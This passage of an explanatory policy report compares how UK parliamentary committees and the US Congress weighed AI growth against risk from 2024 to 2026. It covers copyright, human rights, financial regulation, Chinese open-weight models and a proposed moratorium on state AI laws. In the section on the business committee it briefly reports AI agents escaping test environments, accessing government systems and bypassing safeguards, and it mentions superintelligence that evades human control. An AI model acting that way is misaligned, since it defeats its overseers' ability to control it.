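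The committee's next AI report, in March 2026, focused on the creative sector. The committee had a new chair, Baroness Keeley, and heard 21 witnesses. According to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026), it asked the government to reject a broad copyright exception that would let developers train commercial models on creative work, and to require developers by law to disclose more. It did not want ministers to weaken copyright for "speculative AI gains", as SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* put it.

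Two years after asking for more attention to opportunity, the committee was questioning how much of that opportunity was real. Its position on copyright had not changed, since it had also defended copyright holders in 2024. The creative industries fall within its remit and contribute to growth, so members could set one economic interest against another. No industry makes a similar economic argument for people whom software wrongly refuses a loan.

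### Committees that question regulators

In May 2024, three months after the Lords reported on language models, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of AI*. According to its notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee agreed with the government that existing regulators should each deal with AI in their own sector. It also argued that AI could deliver its promised growth if the public trusted it.

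The MPs found that the AI Safety Institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to this at the 2023 summit. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused. The Lords' complaint about too much attention to safety therefore looks incomplete, because ministers could evidently give safety a great deal of attention without having the power to carry out the tests.

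The Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) began with a question about risk, namely whether regulators were doing enough to protect consumers and financial stability. The committee received 84 written submissions and letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). It concluded that regulators were not doing enough and criticised their "wait and see" approach.

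The committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England to run stress tests to help firms prepare for market shocks that automated systems might cause. It also asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*. The FCA had argued that its existing rules were flexible enough. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* explains that the FCA's Consumer Duty, for example, already requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers, which could steer them away from discriminatory software.

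The request for guidance reaches the fourth step of the check because it has a duty, an actor and a date. India's committee received a warning about banks that depend on similar AI models but made no recommendation on it. The Treasury Committee had an easier task because it dealt with a single industry and the regulator could publish guidance without a new law.

### The human rights inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House, launched an inquiry in July 2025 into whether existing law was enough to protect human rights from AI. It published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, on 14 September 2026. The committee received over 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions, and its adviser was Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics. It lists academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and the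 AI minister among its witnesses, but not people whom an AI system had harmed.

The committee heard about particular uses of AI: sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic prisoners, software that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and face recognition in public places. It concluded that AI made such harm more likely because people often do not know that a system is affecting them, and nobody can easily tell why the system produced a given result. This makes it very hard for them to challenge a decision.

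Members also judged that the government had taken important steps to reduce some AI risks, especially to national security, but had focused on the growth benefits of AI, as several witnesses had told them. One witness said in October 2025 that the government's plan for AI opportunities had little on risk and "no mention of human rights", according to the UK Parliament transcript. In written evidence, the firm Handley Gill made the same point about the plan and the government's response to it. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, called the government's outlook "very optimistic and commercial-focused", as Computer Weekly reported.

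Human rights law binds the government whether or not a plan mentions it, so a plan that omits human rights does not prove neglect. The government made this argument in March 2026, when it was asked how it would build human rights into technology rules. It replied that the UK already complied with its obligations, including through the Human Rights Act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026).

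The committee replied in its notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that existing laws apply mainly when an organisation puts a system to use, and that regulators have no power to test a system before its release or to stop the release. The laws are also spread across many regulators, and nobody coordinates them. If the committee is correct, a person may have a legal right but no regulator able to prevent the harm. The committee also found that developers pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

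Members therefore asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a single independent regulator with the power to punish companies. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations in the report's 233 paragraphs. Under the committee's proposals, the duties would grow with the risk:

- Low-risk uses, such as shopping or planning a social event, would face light requirements.
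- Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to check for threats to human rights, and the most worrying systems would need approval before release.
- The law would ban some uses outright, including subliminal techniques, inferring people's emotions and the inappropriate use of biometric data. A public consultation would settle the exact list.

The committee extended the ban to very powerful AI, such as artificial superintelligence, that risks "widespread and very serious harm", including by evading human control. Parliament would have to decide how to test for that risk before a developer builds the system.

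### The same three risks in two reports

The next table applies the four-step check to discrimination, privacy and catastrophic harm, three risks that both the Lords committee in 2024 and the Joint Committee in 2026 raised. The last two columns cover the requests in each committee's summary and, for the Joint Committee, those in its press notice and the recommendation on superintelligence.

| Risk | Committee | Examined with evidence? | Subject of a recommendation? | Named duty, actor and date? |
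|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Lords | Yes, briefly | Yes, "better assessments and guardrails" | No |
| Discrimination | Joint | Yes, at length | Yes | Duties on developers and deployers, no date |
| Privacy | Lords | Yes, briefly | Yes, in the same phrase | No |
| Privacy | Joint | Yes, at length | Yes | Stronger rules on automated decisions, no date |
| Catastrophic harm | Lords | Yes | Yes | Mandatory tests of some models, no date |
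| Catastrophic harm | Joint | In part | Yes | A ban on some very powerful AI, no date |

The Joint Committee went further than the Lords committee on discrimination and privacy, as its remit would suggest. It examined the law at each stage, from a system's design to the period after its release, and proposed duties for each. The Lords committee treated both subjects in less than three pages and summed up its request in one sentence.

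The committees' conclusions on catastrophic harm are more surprising. The Lords thought a catastrophe unlikely but still asked for mandatory tests. The Joint Committee asked for a ban, the strongest measure available, although it had examined this risk the least of the three. Its chapter on human rights has sections on equality, privacy, the right to a remedy and "other rights", but none specifically on the loss of human control, although the committee did question two professors, Ethan Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy, about the future of AI. A minister who disliked the ban could object that the evidence for it was thin. Neither the committee's summary nor its press notice mentions superintelligence, so readers of those documents would not learn of the proposed ban.

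A member's personal commitment may help explain the recommendation. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, planned to introduce his own bill against superintelligence in the week before the report came out. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). However, Lord Alton chaired the meetings where the committee questioned the minister and agreed the report, and ten members attended the latter.

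Neither committee set a deadline for these requests. The Joint Committee called for "immediate action", but a new law needs time in Parliament, which normally only the government can provide. The Treasury Committee's firm deadline therefore reflects the kind of remedy it wanted as well as its concern about risk.

### Whether rights cost growth

Although growth is not part of its remit, the Joint Committee told the government that none of its proposals need compromise the use of AI to generate growth, "where it can be done safely". It quoted a witness who said that "the only growth worth having is one that protects human rights".

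These two statements support different policies. The first is a factual claim that rights and growth are compatible. It could turn out to be wrong, because prior approval delays products and a ban loses whatever the banned product would have earned. The second gives rights priority even if protecting them means giving something up. A legislator who accepts the second does not need the first, but a government that cares most about growth may be persuaded only by the first.

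The design of the committee's proposals gives the factual claim some support. Light duties for low-risk systems would spare most small businesses, and the committee said that legislation should not place "unjustified burdens" on companies. It also discussed whether regulation stifles or supports innovation, but only for about a page. Its proposals would probably cost less than applying the same duties to every system, but they may still cost something.

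A new prime minister took office as the Joint Committee on Human Rights was finishing its inquiry, and in July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gained a wider role and a place at Cabinet meetings. The committee presented these changes as an opportunity to drive growth "while respecting rights".

### A business committee asks for controls

Two months later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which made recommendations on safety. The report opens with an estimate of what AI could add to the UK's output. It then argues that the gains depend on people and companies adopting AI, which they will not do unless they trust it. It notes that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

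The committee used this growth argument to identify ten gaps in the UK's safety framework. The government has no legal right to access models before release and no power to halt their deployment. Companies do not have to report incidents or prove that a model is safe before releasing it. The committee also found inadequate liability and redress, too little protection for whistleblowers, and too few safeguards for models that developers release for anyone to download and cannot then recall.

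These gaps concern dangers to the public as well as to customers, which suggests that a growth argument can justify protecting more than the people who buy the product. But the need for trust gives no reason to stop a dangerous practice if it stays secret and trust remains high. The committee covered this case by also proposing a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which does not depend on what the public believes.

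Witnesses may have influenced the committee as much as its remit did. It opened its safety inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. It immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). India's committee also heard from companies, but not from anyone who had left one in protest.

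By late 2026, the rights committee and the business committee had both asked for legal duties on developers and power to stop dangerous systems. The rights committee was concerned mainly with discrimination, privacy and redress, and the business committee with escape from control, testing and irreversible release. In 2024, the Lords committee and the Commons science committee had both supported the government's reliance on existing regulators. The 2026 committees had seen more incidents and two more years without a law. All four committees reported problems with relying on developers' voluntary cooperation. The Lords committee distrusted voluntary commitments in 2024, the Commons science committee found a few months later that access to models had failed, and both 2026 committees found that developers' cooperation with the AI Security Institute was still voluntary.

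### How the government replied

The UK government published *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI and creative technology scaleups'* (2025) on 3 April 2025, two months after the growth-led report it answered. In the debate that June, the minister said the government shared the committee's ambition for these companies, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2025).

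The reply to the human rights report was due on 14 November 2026. When it did not appear, campaigners and academics wrote to the prime minister to complain and ask for it. Their letter went online on 1 December as the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The signatories suspected that the delay reflected a habit of overlooking human rights. Privacy International, which had testified to the inquiry, said that the deadline had passed "with no commitments".

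The difference fits the view that growth proposals are considered more quickly, but two replies are too few to establish it. The human rights report asked for a new law and a new regulator, which take longer to consider than help for start-ups. The Lords committee also had to wait about eleven weeks, past the two-month mark, to publish the government's reply to its copyright report, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

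The government has acted on some risks. In 2024 it promised legislation on the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a separate bill. In October 2026 it proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The clause would meet the demands for access that committees had made since 2024. Its inclusion in a security law fits the Joint Committee's remark that the government had done most on national security.

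Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that ministers would use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek international safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law. The business committee also wants an international convention, alongside domestic laws. An agreement between countries makes sense for advanced models, because most of them come from American and Chinese companies. Seeking one is a weaker reason to postpone rules on how British prisons profile inmates or British employers monitor staff, because Parliament can regulate those without waiting for other countries.

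## What did the US Congress's AI reports recommend, and whom did its hearings hear?

In 2024 a bipartisan group in each chamber of the US Congress published a report on AI. The two groups tried to cover AI policy as a whole, as India's communications committee did, whereas most of the UK committees examined one part of it. Neither group was a standing committee, so both had to leave drafting laws to colleagues. In November 2026 two House committee chairs published a narrower report on Chinese AI models, in which they gave security more weight than an economic benefit.

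### The Senate roadmap

The first report, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is a 31-page "roadmap" published on 15 May. The Democrats Chuck Schumer (then majority leader) and Martin Heinrich wrote it with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. It followed nine "AI Insight Forums" in autumn 2023, where senators talked with more than 150 experts from companies, universities, labour unions and civil rights groups.

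The senators had prepared with off-the-record briefings, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024). They also held the forums behind closed doors. Elizabeth Warren, another Democratic senator, objected that technology billionaires wanted "to lobby Congress behind closed doors with no questions asked". The working group published a list of participants with links to their written statements, but outsiders could not see how the senators had questioned them.

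In their most concrete request, the senators asked the executive branch and the Senate Appropriations Committee, which drafts spending bills, to reach at least $32 billion a year in funding for non-defence AI innovation "as soon as possible". An earlier national commission on AI and security had proposed that level. It is about eleven times the $2.9 billion that the federal government invested in AI research and development in 2023, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same things. On the four-step check, the request lacks only a date.

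Many of the requests about harm were weaker than the spending request. The senators encouraged committees to "consider" legislation to protect children from AI-powered harms online, to "explore mechanisms" against fraud, and to review whether some uses should be "extremely limited or banned". They welcomed a bill to have the Bureau of Labor Statistics record how automation affects jobs, and supported a study of gaps in financial regulation. Both measures would collect information without requiring companies to change what they do. But the spending request also covered research on privacy and transparency, and the government's new AI Safety Institute. Some requests in the innovation chapter were vague too.

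In the roadmap's introduction, the senators named "potential doomsday scenarios" among the dangers that had led them to form the group, and one forum dealt with safeguards against AI risks. They also asked for defence money to assess and reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI might worsen, and for model evaluation tools at the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Another item paired support for AI-assisted chemical and biological synthesis with safeguards against dangerous pathogens. These practical measures place catastrophic risk within national security, where spending is easier to win, but funding tests does not oblige developers to submit their models.

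Trade press and campaigners noticed the imbalance. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails", and Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* reported almost uniformly negative reactions from civil society. In Public Citizen's *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act*, the consumer group's president credited the senators with naming the main issues but said they had endorsed few solutions. Kak and Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wanted companies to be required to show that products are safe before release.

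Schumer replied that the roadmap was meant to inform committees, not to produce legislation, as Lawfare reported. He hoped the committees would send bipartisan bills to the floor before the end of 2024. This is a fair reason for some of the vagueness, since four senators cannot commit the committees to a text, but it does not explain why the same four could agree on a figure of $32 billion. In December 2024 Alondra Nelson, a scholar of science policy, judged that Congress had "mostly failed to act on AI governance".

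### The critics' alternative

A week after the roadmap, thirteen organisations contributed to a shadow report, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). They argued that a process led by industry had produced a result that suited industry. They cited a count by the news site Tech Policy Press, which found that 41 percent of forum participants had ties to the technology industry, and added that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had spent $64 million on federal lobbying in the previous year. These figures show that the industry had access to senators, but not what the senators would have written without it. By the same count, most forum participants had no such ties.

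The contributors organised their own evidence into eleven subjects, including racial justice, workers' rights, privacy, competition, poverty and climate change, with links to 206 resources. They complained that the forum on "high impact" uses had included no critics of police technology, and that the forum on national security had included no critics of the technology used to police migrants. Those omissions affected what senators could learn, because a company that sells face recognition software has little reason to describe the software's mistakes.

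The critics overstated their case in places. They said that the roadmap left out AI's effects on the environment entirely, but the senators had asked for data centres to be included in federal energy surveys. Spencer Overton, a law professor quoted in the shadow report, noted that the roadmap contains the word "innovation" 28 times and "bias" three times, but the senators also discussed discrimination in other terms, for instance when they asked committees to explore how AI might affect some groups differently. None of the shadow report's eleven subjects is catastrophic risk, so even a report that puts harm first can leave out a kind of harm that its contributors do not work on.

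### The House Task Force

The House followed with a much longer report. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed 12 members from each party to a task force, with the Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and the Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. The task force was meant to set out the standards and actions needed "to both protect consumers and foster continued investment and innovation in AI". It published its report on 17 December 2024, with 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) gives the number of recommendations as 85.

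Kudrin and colleagues go through the report chapter by chapter and describe about 30 requests. The table sorts them by purpose. The proportions are rough because a few requests serve two purposes.

| Purpose | Share of the requests described | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Promote AI | Nearly half | Move university research to market, train workers, ease compliance for small businesses |
| Study or clarify | About one in six | Study federal and state AI laws, clarify how copyright law applies |
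| Protect people | Nearly half | Pass a general privacy law, keep people involved in significant decisions, combat deepfakes |

By this measure the task force gave protection about as much room as promotion, but few of its protective requests would create a legal duty for a company. The clearest exceptions are the privacy law and new rights for people whose likeness appears in deepfakes. Federal agencies would have to disclose more about the AI they use, but that duty falls on government. The task force made five recommendations on bias, including that developers keep people involved in significant decisions and that sectoral regulators have the knowledge and resources to deal with the risk. On the four-step check, bias reached the third step. The recommendations named some actors but, as Kudrin and colleagues describe them, set no deadlines.

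The task force wanted to regulate AI sector by sector and in small steps. Existing regulators would each deal with AI in their own field, as in the UK, and Congress would fill gaps as they appeared. A regulator who knows hospitals can judge a diagnostic tool better than a general AI office can. But a hospital, a bank and a criminal may all use the same general-purpose model, and each regulator would see only one use, with none responsible for the model itself.

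### Catastrophic risk and "demonstrable" harm

None of the 15 chapters in the House report is about catastrophic risk or the loss of human control. The chapters on national security and open systems come closest. In the national security chapter, the task force concentrated on the armed forces' use of AI and on China. In the open systems chapter, it considered models whose weights, the numerical values that determine a model's behaviour, anyone can download. It listed misuse by malicious actors and help to foreign rivals among the dangers. It did not recommend restrictions, but left room for them later.

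The task force told policymakers to focus on demonstrable rather than speculative harms from synthetic images, video and audio. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, thought the whole report took this approach and praised it for rejecting "AI doom" scenarios. The approach is sensible for deepfakes, because police and regulators can count the victims. For a catastrophe, it has the same weakness as the strong reading of India's "Innovation over Restraint".

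Other readers found more concern about new dangers in the same report. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for strict safety rules, welcomed the task force's statement that some AI risks are "truly new" and its support for more investment in evaluations. The text supports both readings. Twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats had to agree on it, and both sides can accept a sentence that recognises new risks without saying what to do about them.

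Business reactions were warm. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), an official called AI essential to economic growth and said the findings closely matched the Chamber's own call for sector-specific rules. Civil society reactions were more mixed than they had been for the Senate roadmap. Among the fifteen that Iyer and Hendrix collected, the digital rights group Access Now was encouraged by the recommendations on discrimination, while Kate Brennan of AI Now found the report "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption". Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, objected that regulators would mostly act after harm had happened, and wanted safety requirements early in a product's development.

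Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was among the supporters of lighter regulation who also criticized the task force. He said that it had avoided deciding what to do about state AI laws. The task force had described several ways for Congress to override those laws and recommended a study. Congress's attempt to stop states from regulating AI, and the federal safety bills of 2026, came later.

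According to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*, quick action on the recommendations was unlikely, and Obernolte did not know whether the task force would continue. Measures to expand AI moved faster. Brennan pointed out that in the week of the report, both chambers passed a defence bill with provisions to speed up the military's adoption of AI. Less than a month later, President Biden ordered agencies to support new data centres. Soon afterwards, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on responsible AI. The task force did not cause these actions, but its proposals for promoting AI matched what both administrations already wanted, while its proposals for protecting people depended on Congress being willing to legislate.

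### Who testified at the Senate's hearings

The Insight Forums were private, but Senate committees also hold public hearings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. The hearings produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, on subjects from general rules for AI to journalism and election deepfakes.

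Leach listed the witnesses by employer and type of organisation, then looked for recurring themes in what witnesses and senators said. Leach coded the transcripts one statement at a time, usually about three lines, while writing memos on which shared understandings of AI arise in the hearings. Two older works guided the choice of themes. The political theorist Steven Lukes described a form of power that works by shaping what people believe their interests to be, and Langdon Winner argued that societies have the widest choice about a technology when they first introduce it.

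Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry. The appendix gives a more varied picture.

| Affiliation in Leach's appendix | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology company | 8 |
| Both research and the technology industry | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| University, with no industry tie listed | 4 |
| News and broadcasting | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

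Eight of the 21 witnesses, or 38 percent, worked only for technology companies. Counting everyone with a past or present tie to the industry raises the share to 62 percent. (In the text, Leach instead gives ten of sixteen participants, which does not match the appendix.) The 38 percent share is close to the 41 percent reported for the closed forums, although the two counts may define a tie to industry differently. No witness was listed as affiliated with a trade union or civil rights organisation.

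A witness's affiliation is also a poor guide to their opinions. Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach lists under both research and industry, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. William Saunders had left OpenAI before he testified at a hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives". Former employees can be an industry's sharpest critics, as the UK business committee found when it began its own inquiry by hearing from some.

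Leach focuses on three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company's tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems could not. At a later hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, gave curing cancer as an example of AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out Altman's qualification. Leach argues that such promises make present harms seem acceptable in exchange. The largest figure came from Russell, an academic, who put the cash value of general AI, meaning systems that match people across most tasks, at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the whole US stock market, and notes that Russell did not explain the estimate at the hearing.

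The second idea is that nobody can stop AI. An executive of the chip company NVIDIA said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker had used the same image. If senators believe this, they will consider how to live with AI but not whether to build some systems at all. Entman describes a close parallel in the Gulf War debate, in which almost nobody argued for negotiation.

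Leach calls the third idea AI nationalism, the belief that American companies promote American values and that heavy regulation is foreign. The head of one AI company warned senators against adopting China's approach and contrasted it with the traditional American reliance on markets. IBM's chief privacy officer asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The House Task Force later recommended a similar approach, regulation by sector. Academic experts and UK ministers have also supported that approach, so the similarity does not prove that IBM or its competitors persuaded the Task Force.

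Leach's evidence for influence is limited. The study covers one subcommittee, and one person did the coding, with no second reader to check it. Leach presents representative examples but does not count how often senators repeated or challenged industry claims. Some senators may also have held these views before the hearings.

Some of the examples can be read differently. Leach quotes Blumenthal's remark that a pause in AI development was not "going to happen" as a sign that he thought AI development was inevitable. But in the same passage Blumenthal compared the industry to a gold rush with "no rules" and too few law enforcers, which sounds like an argument for regulation. Senators did not always side with AI companies. Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty recalled a 2024 hearing on AI and journalism at which members of both parties agreed that developers should not train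 models on publishers' work without permission or payment. In that case another industry with its own economic interest opposed the developers, much as the creative industries did before the House of Lords.

Leach is openly critical of the technology and regards much of what companies promise as hype. In this view, the harms that legislators neglect are current ones, such as discrimination and energy use, which leaves little room for the possibility that the promises are partly true and the dangers correspondingly larger. Altman told the subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. The hearings therefore did include catastrophic risk, and some of the people who raised it had also promised the benefits. Leach's point about inevitability is strongest here, because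 a senator who thinks a danger is near and a pause is impossible has few remedies left to consider.

### When cheap models come from China

In April 2026 two House committees began investigating why American companies were using open-weight models from Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the resulting report on 20 November under the names of its chair, Andrew Garbarino, and the chair of the Select Committee on China, John Moolenaar, both Republicans.

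The chairs accepted the economic case for these models. They found that companies chose the models for their low cost, adaptability and near-frontier performance, and that no American open-weight model competed at the same price. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used them for customer assistance, coding and stocktaking. The chairs had already conceded that the models could offer "lower costs" and "greater customization" in a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

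The chairs weigh several dangers against these gains. A model may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect, and companies can build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Chinese developers have begun asking some large commercial users for separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. The models can also help attackers. In September an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It performed about as well as an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far.

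The chairs made 12 recommendations. The strictest would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also proposed a list of the AI components in a product and an American open-weight programme. They therefore put security ahead of cost where a failure would do most damage, but would let other private companies continue to use Chinese models.

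The chairs also presented security as a way of avoiding later costs. Their main precedent is network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small and rural telephone companies bought because it was cheap and worked well. A House committee warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. If AI models follow the same course, a company that saves money now will lose more when it has to replace them. The comparison is imperfect because a company can switch models without removing physical equipment. The chairs, however, expect copies and adapted versions of models to be harder to trace than equipment, and expect that replacing them can take months.

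This reasoning is far more precautionary than the House Task Force's advice on synthetic media. The chairs complained that in earlier cases "the warning came early" but the response came too late, and they asked for action before the dependence became entrenched. They used competitiveness, often an argument against rules, as an argument for them. Two years earlier, the task force had found insufficient reason to restrict open-weight models. Models became far more capable in between, which is a good reason to reconsider. The models' foreign origin probably mattered too, since a member of Congress can restrict a Chinese product without opposing an American industry.

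The witnesses deserve the same scrutiny as those at the Senate hearings. The chairs questioned the three companies that used the models, received classified briefings and held closed roundtables with officials, industry and academics. They also consulted leading American AI developers, which compete with the Chinese models and would gain customers from a restriction. This commercial interest is no reason to dismiss their evidence, particularly as a government agency had also tested Zhipu's model.

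Other members of Congress have wanted cheap American models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Two senior House Republicans urged President Trump to support low-cost American models for the sake of economic security (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) said American companies should not have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

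An American alternative would reduce dependence on China and the risk of hidden behaviour that serves Beijing. It would do less to prevent misuse. The chairs cited breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A rule about what American contractors may install would not have stopped that attacker. The chairs also warned that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars, because its weights are public. An equally capable American model with public weights would have the same weakness, so its builders would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to release.

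## What happened when growth arguments were used against US state AI laws?

The House chairs who wrote about Chinese models in 2026 treated competition with China as a reason for rules, but in 2025 House Republicans had treated it as a reason for Congress to block state AI laws. They argued that complying with the patchwork of different laws that states were passing would slow American companies and help China.

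### A clause in a budget bill

Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the proposal on 11 May 2025 as part of the bill that carried President Trump's tax cuts. His committee's *Committee Print* (2025) gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. It also barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems covered software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision, so the term could include programs that screen tenants or job applicants.

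The budget bill suited the moratorium because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but senators can strike parts of such a bill that have no real effect on federal money. The $500 million tied the moratorium to spending. Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the House Task Force on AI in 2024, gave a different reason for the link, saying it would be "nonsensical" to spend that sum on AI while state laws interfered with its use.

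The exceptions in the text favoured growth. States could keep enforcing laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI or speed up its adoption. They could enforce laws that restricted AI only if those laws treated it like any comparable technology. For example, a state could still use its ordinary fraud law to prosecute someone who cloned a voice to commit fraud, but it could not enforce a law requiring chatbots to remind children that they were talking to a machine.

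*US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the committee approved the text early on 14 May, after Democrats failed to remove the moratorium. The Markup (2025) gives the vote as 30 to 24, along party lines, while IAPP gives it as 29 to 24. The full House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May. By then, IAPP reported, the bill exempted state laws with criminal penalties.

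### The evidence for the patchwork argument

A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation on 21 May, a week after the full committee voted and a day before the House did. The transcript is the committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute supported the moratorium, while Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute opposed it. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, wanted a single federal framework and was willing to accept simple mandatory disclosures.

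Republicans relied most on the number of state AI bills. John Joyce, reading out Guthrie's statement, said that state legislators had introduced over 1,000 since January. The Transparency Coalition, a group that supports AI legislation, had counted nearly 600, according to The Markup. Neither figure measures what companies have to do, because most bills never become law. Inside Global Tech (2025) reported that states passed dozens of AI laws in 2024 and the first months of 2025. Kak told the subcommittee that about half of the proposed state laws concerned deepfakes, and many such laws bind the people who make or share the fakes rather than the companies that build models.

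Nobody at the hearing said how many state laws placed duties on developers, and at that point few did. The broadest was Colorado's 2024 law, which covered developers and deployers of systems that make important decisions about people. California passed a law the same year requiring developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. California and New York followed in late 2025 with laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

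These later laws resemble each other. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. A patchwork of state laws adds to compliance costs only to the extent that the laws differ. Suppose that a safety plan costs a developer $1 million to write and $50,000 to adapt for each further state. Ten similar laws would cost the developer $1.45 million, whereas ten laws that each required a new plan would cost $10 million. The argument for a moratorium depends on companies facing something closer to the second case, and no witness showed that they did.

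The compliance costs that members and witnesses cited came from Europe. Guthrie mentioned a study that put the cost of meeting one requirement of the EU's AI Act at €330,000. Others cited a survey in which European businesses said they spent 40 percent of their IT budgets on complying with regulation. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked Heather what conflicting state laws would cost. Heather repeated the European figure and said of Colorado's law, which had not yet taken effect, "I don't know that there is good data out there."

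The European figures would be weak evidence against a patchwork of state laws even if they were exact, because the AI Act is one law for 27 countries. Heather himself said that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately. If companies struggle with the Act, the cause is more likely its strictness than a patchwork, and an equally strict federal law would also burden American companies. The committee had combined two complaints, that state laws differ and that they are burdensome. A uniform federal law would address the first, but only weaker rules would address the second. The moratorium addressed both because it offered no federal rules in place of the state ones.

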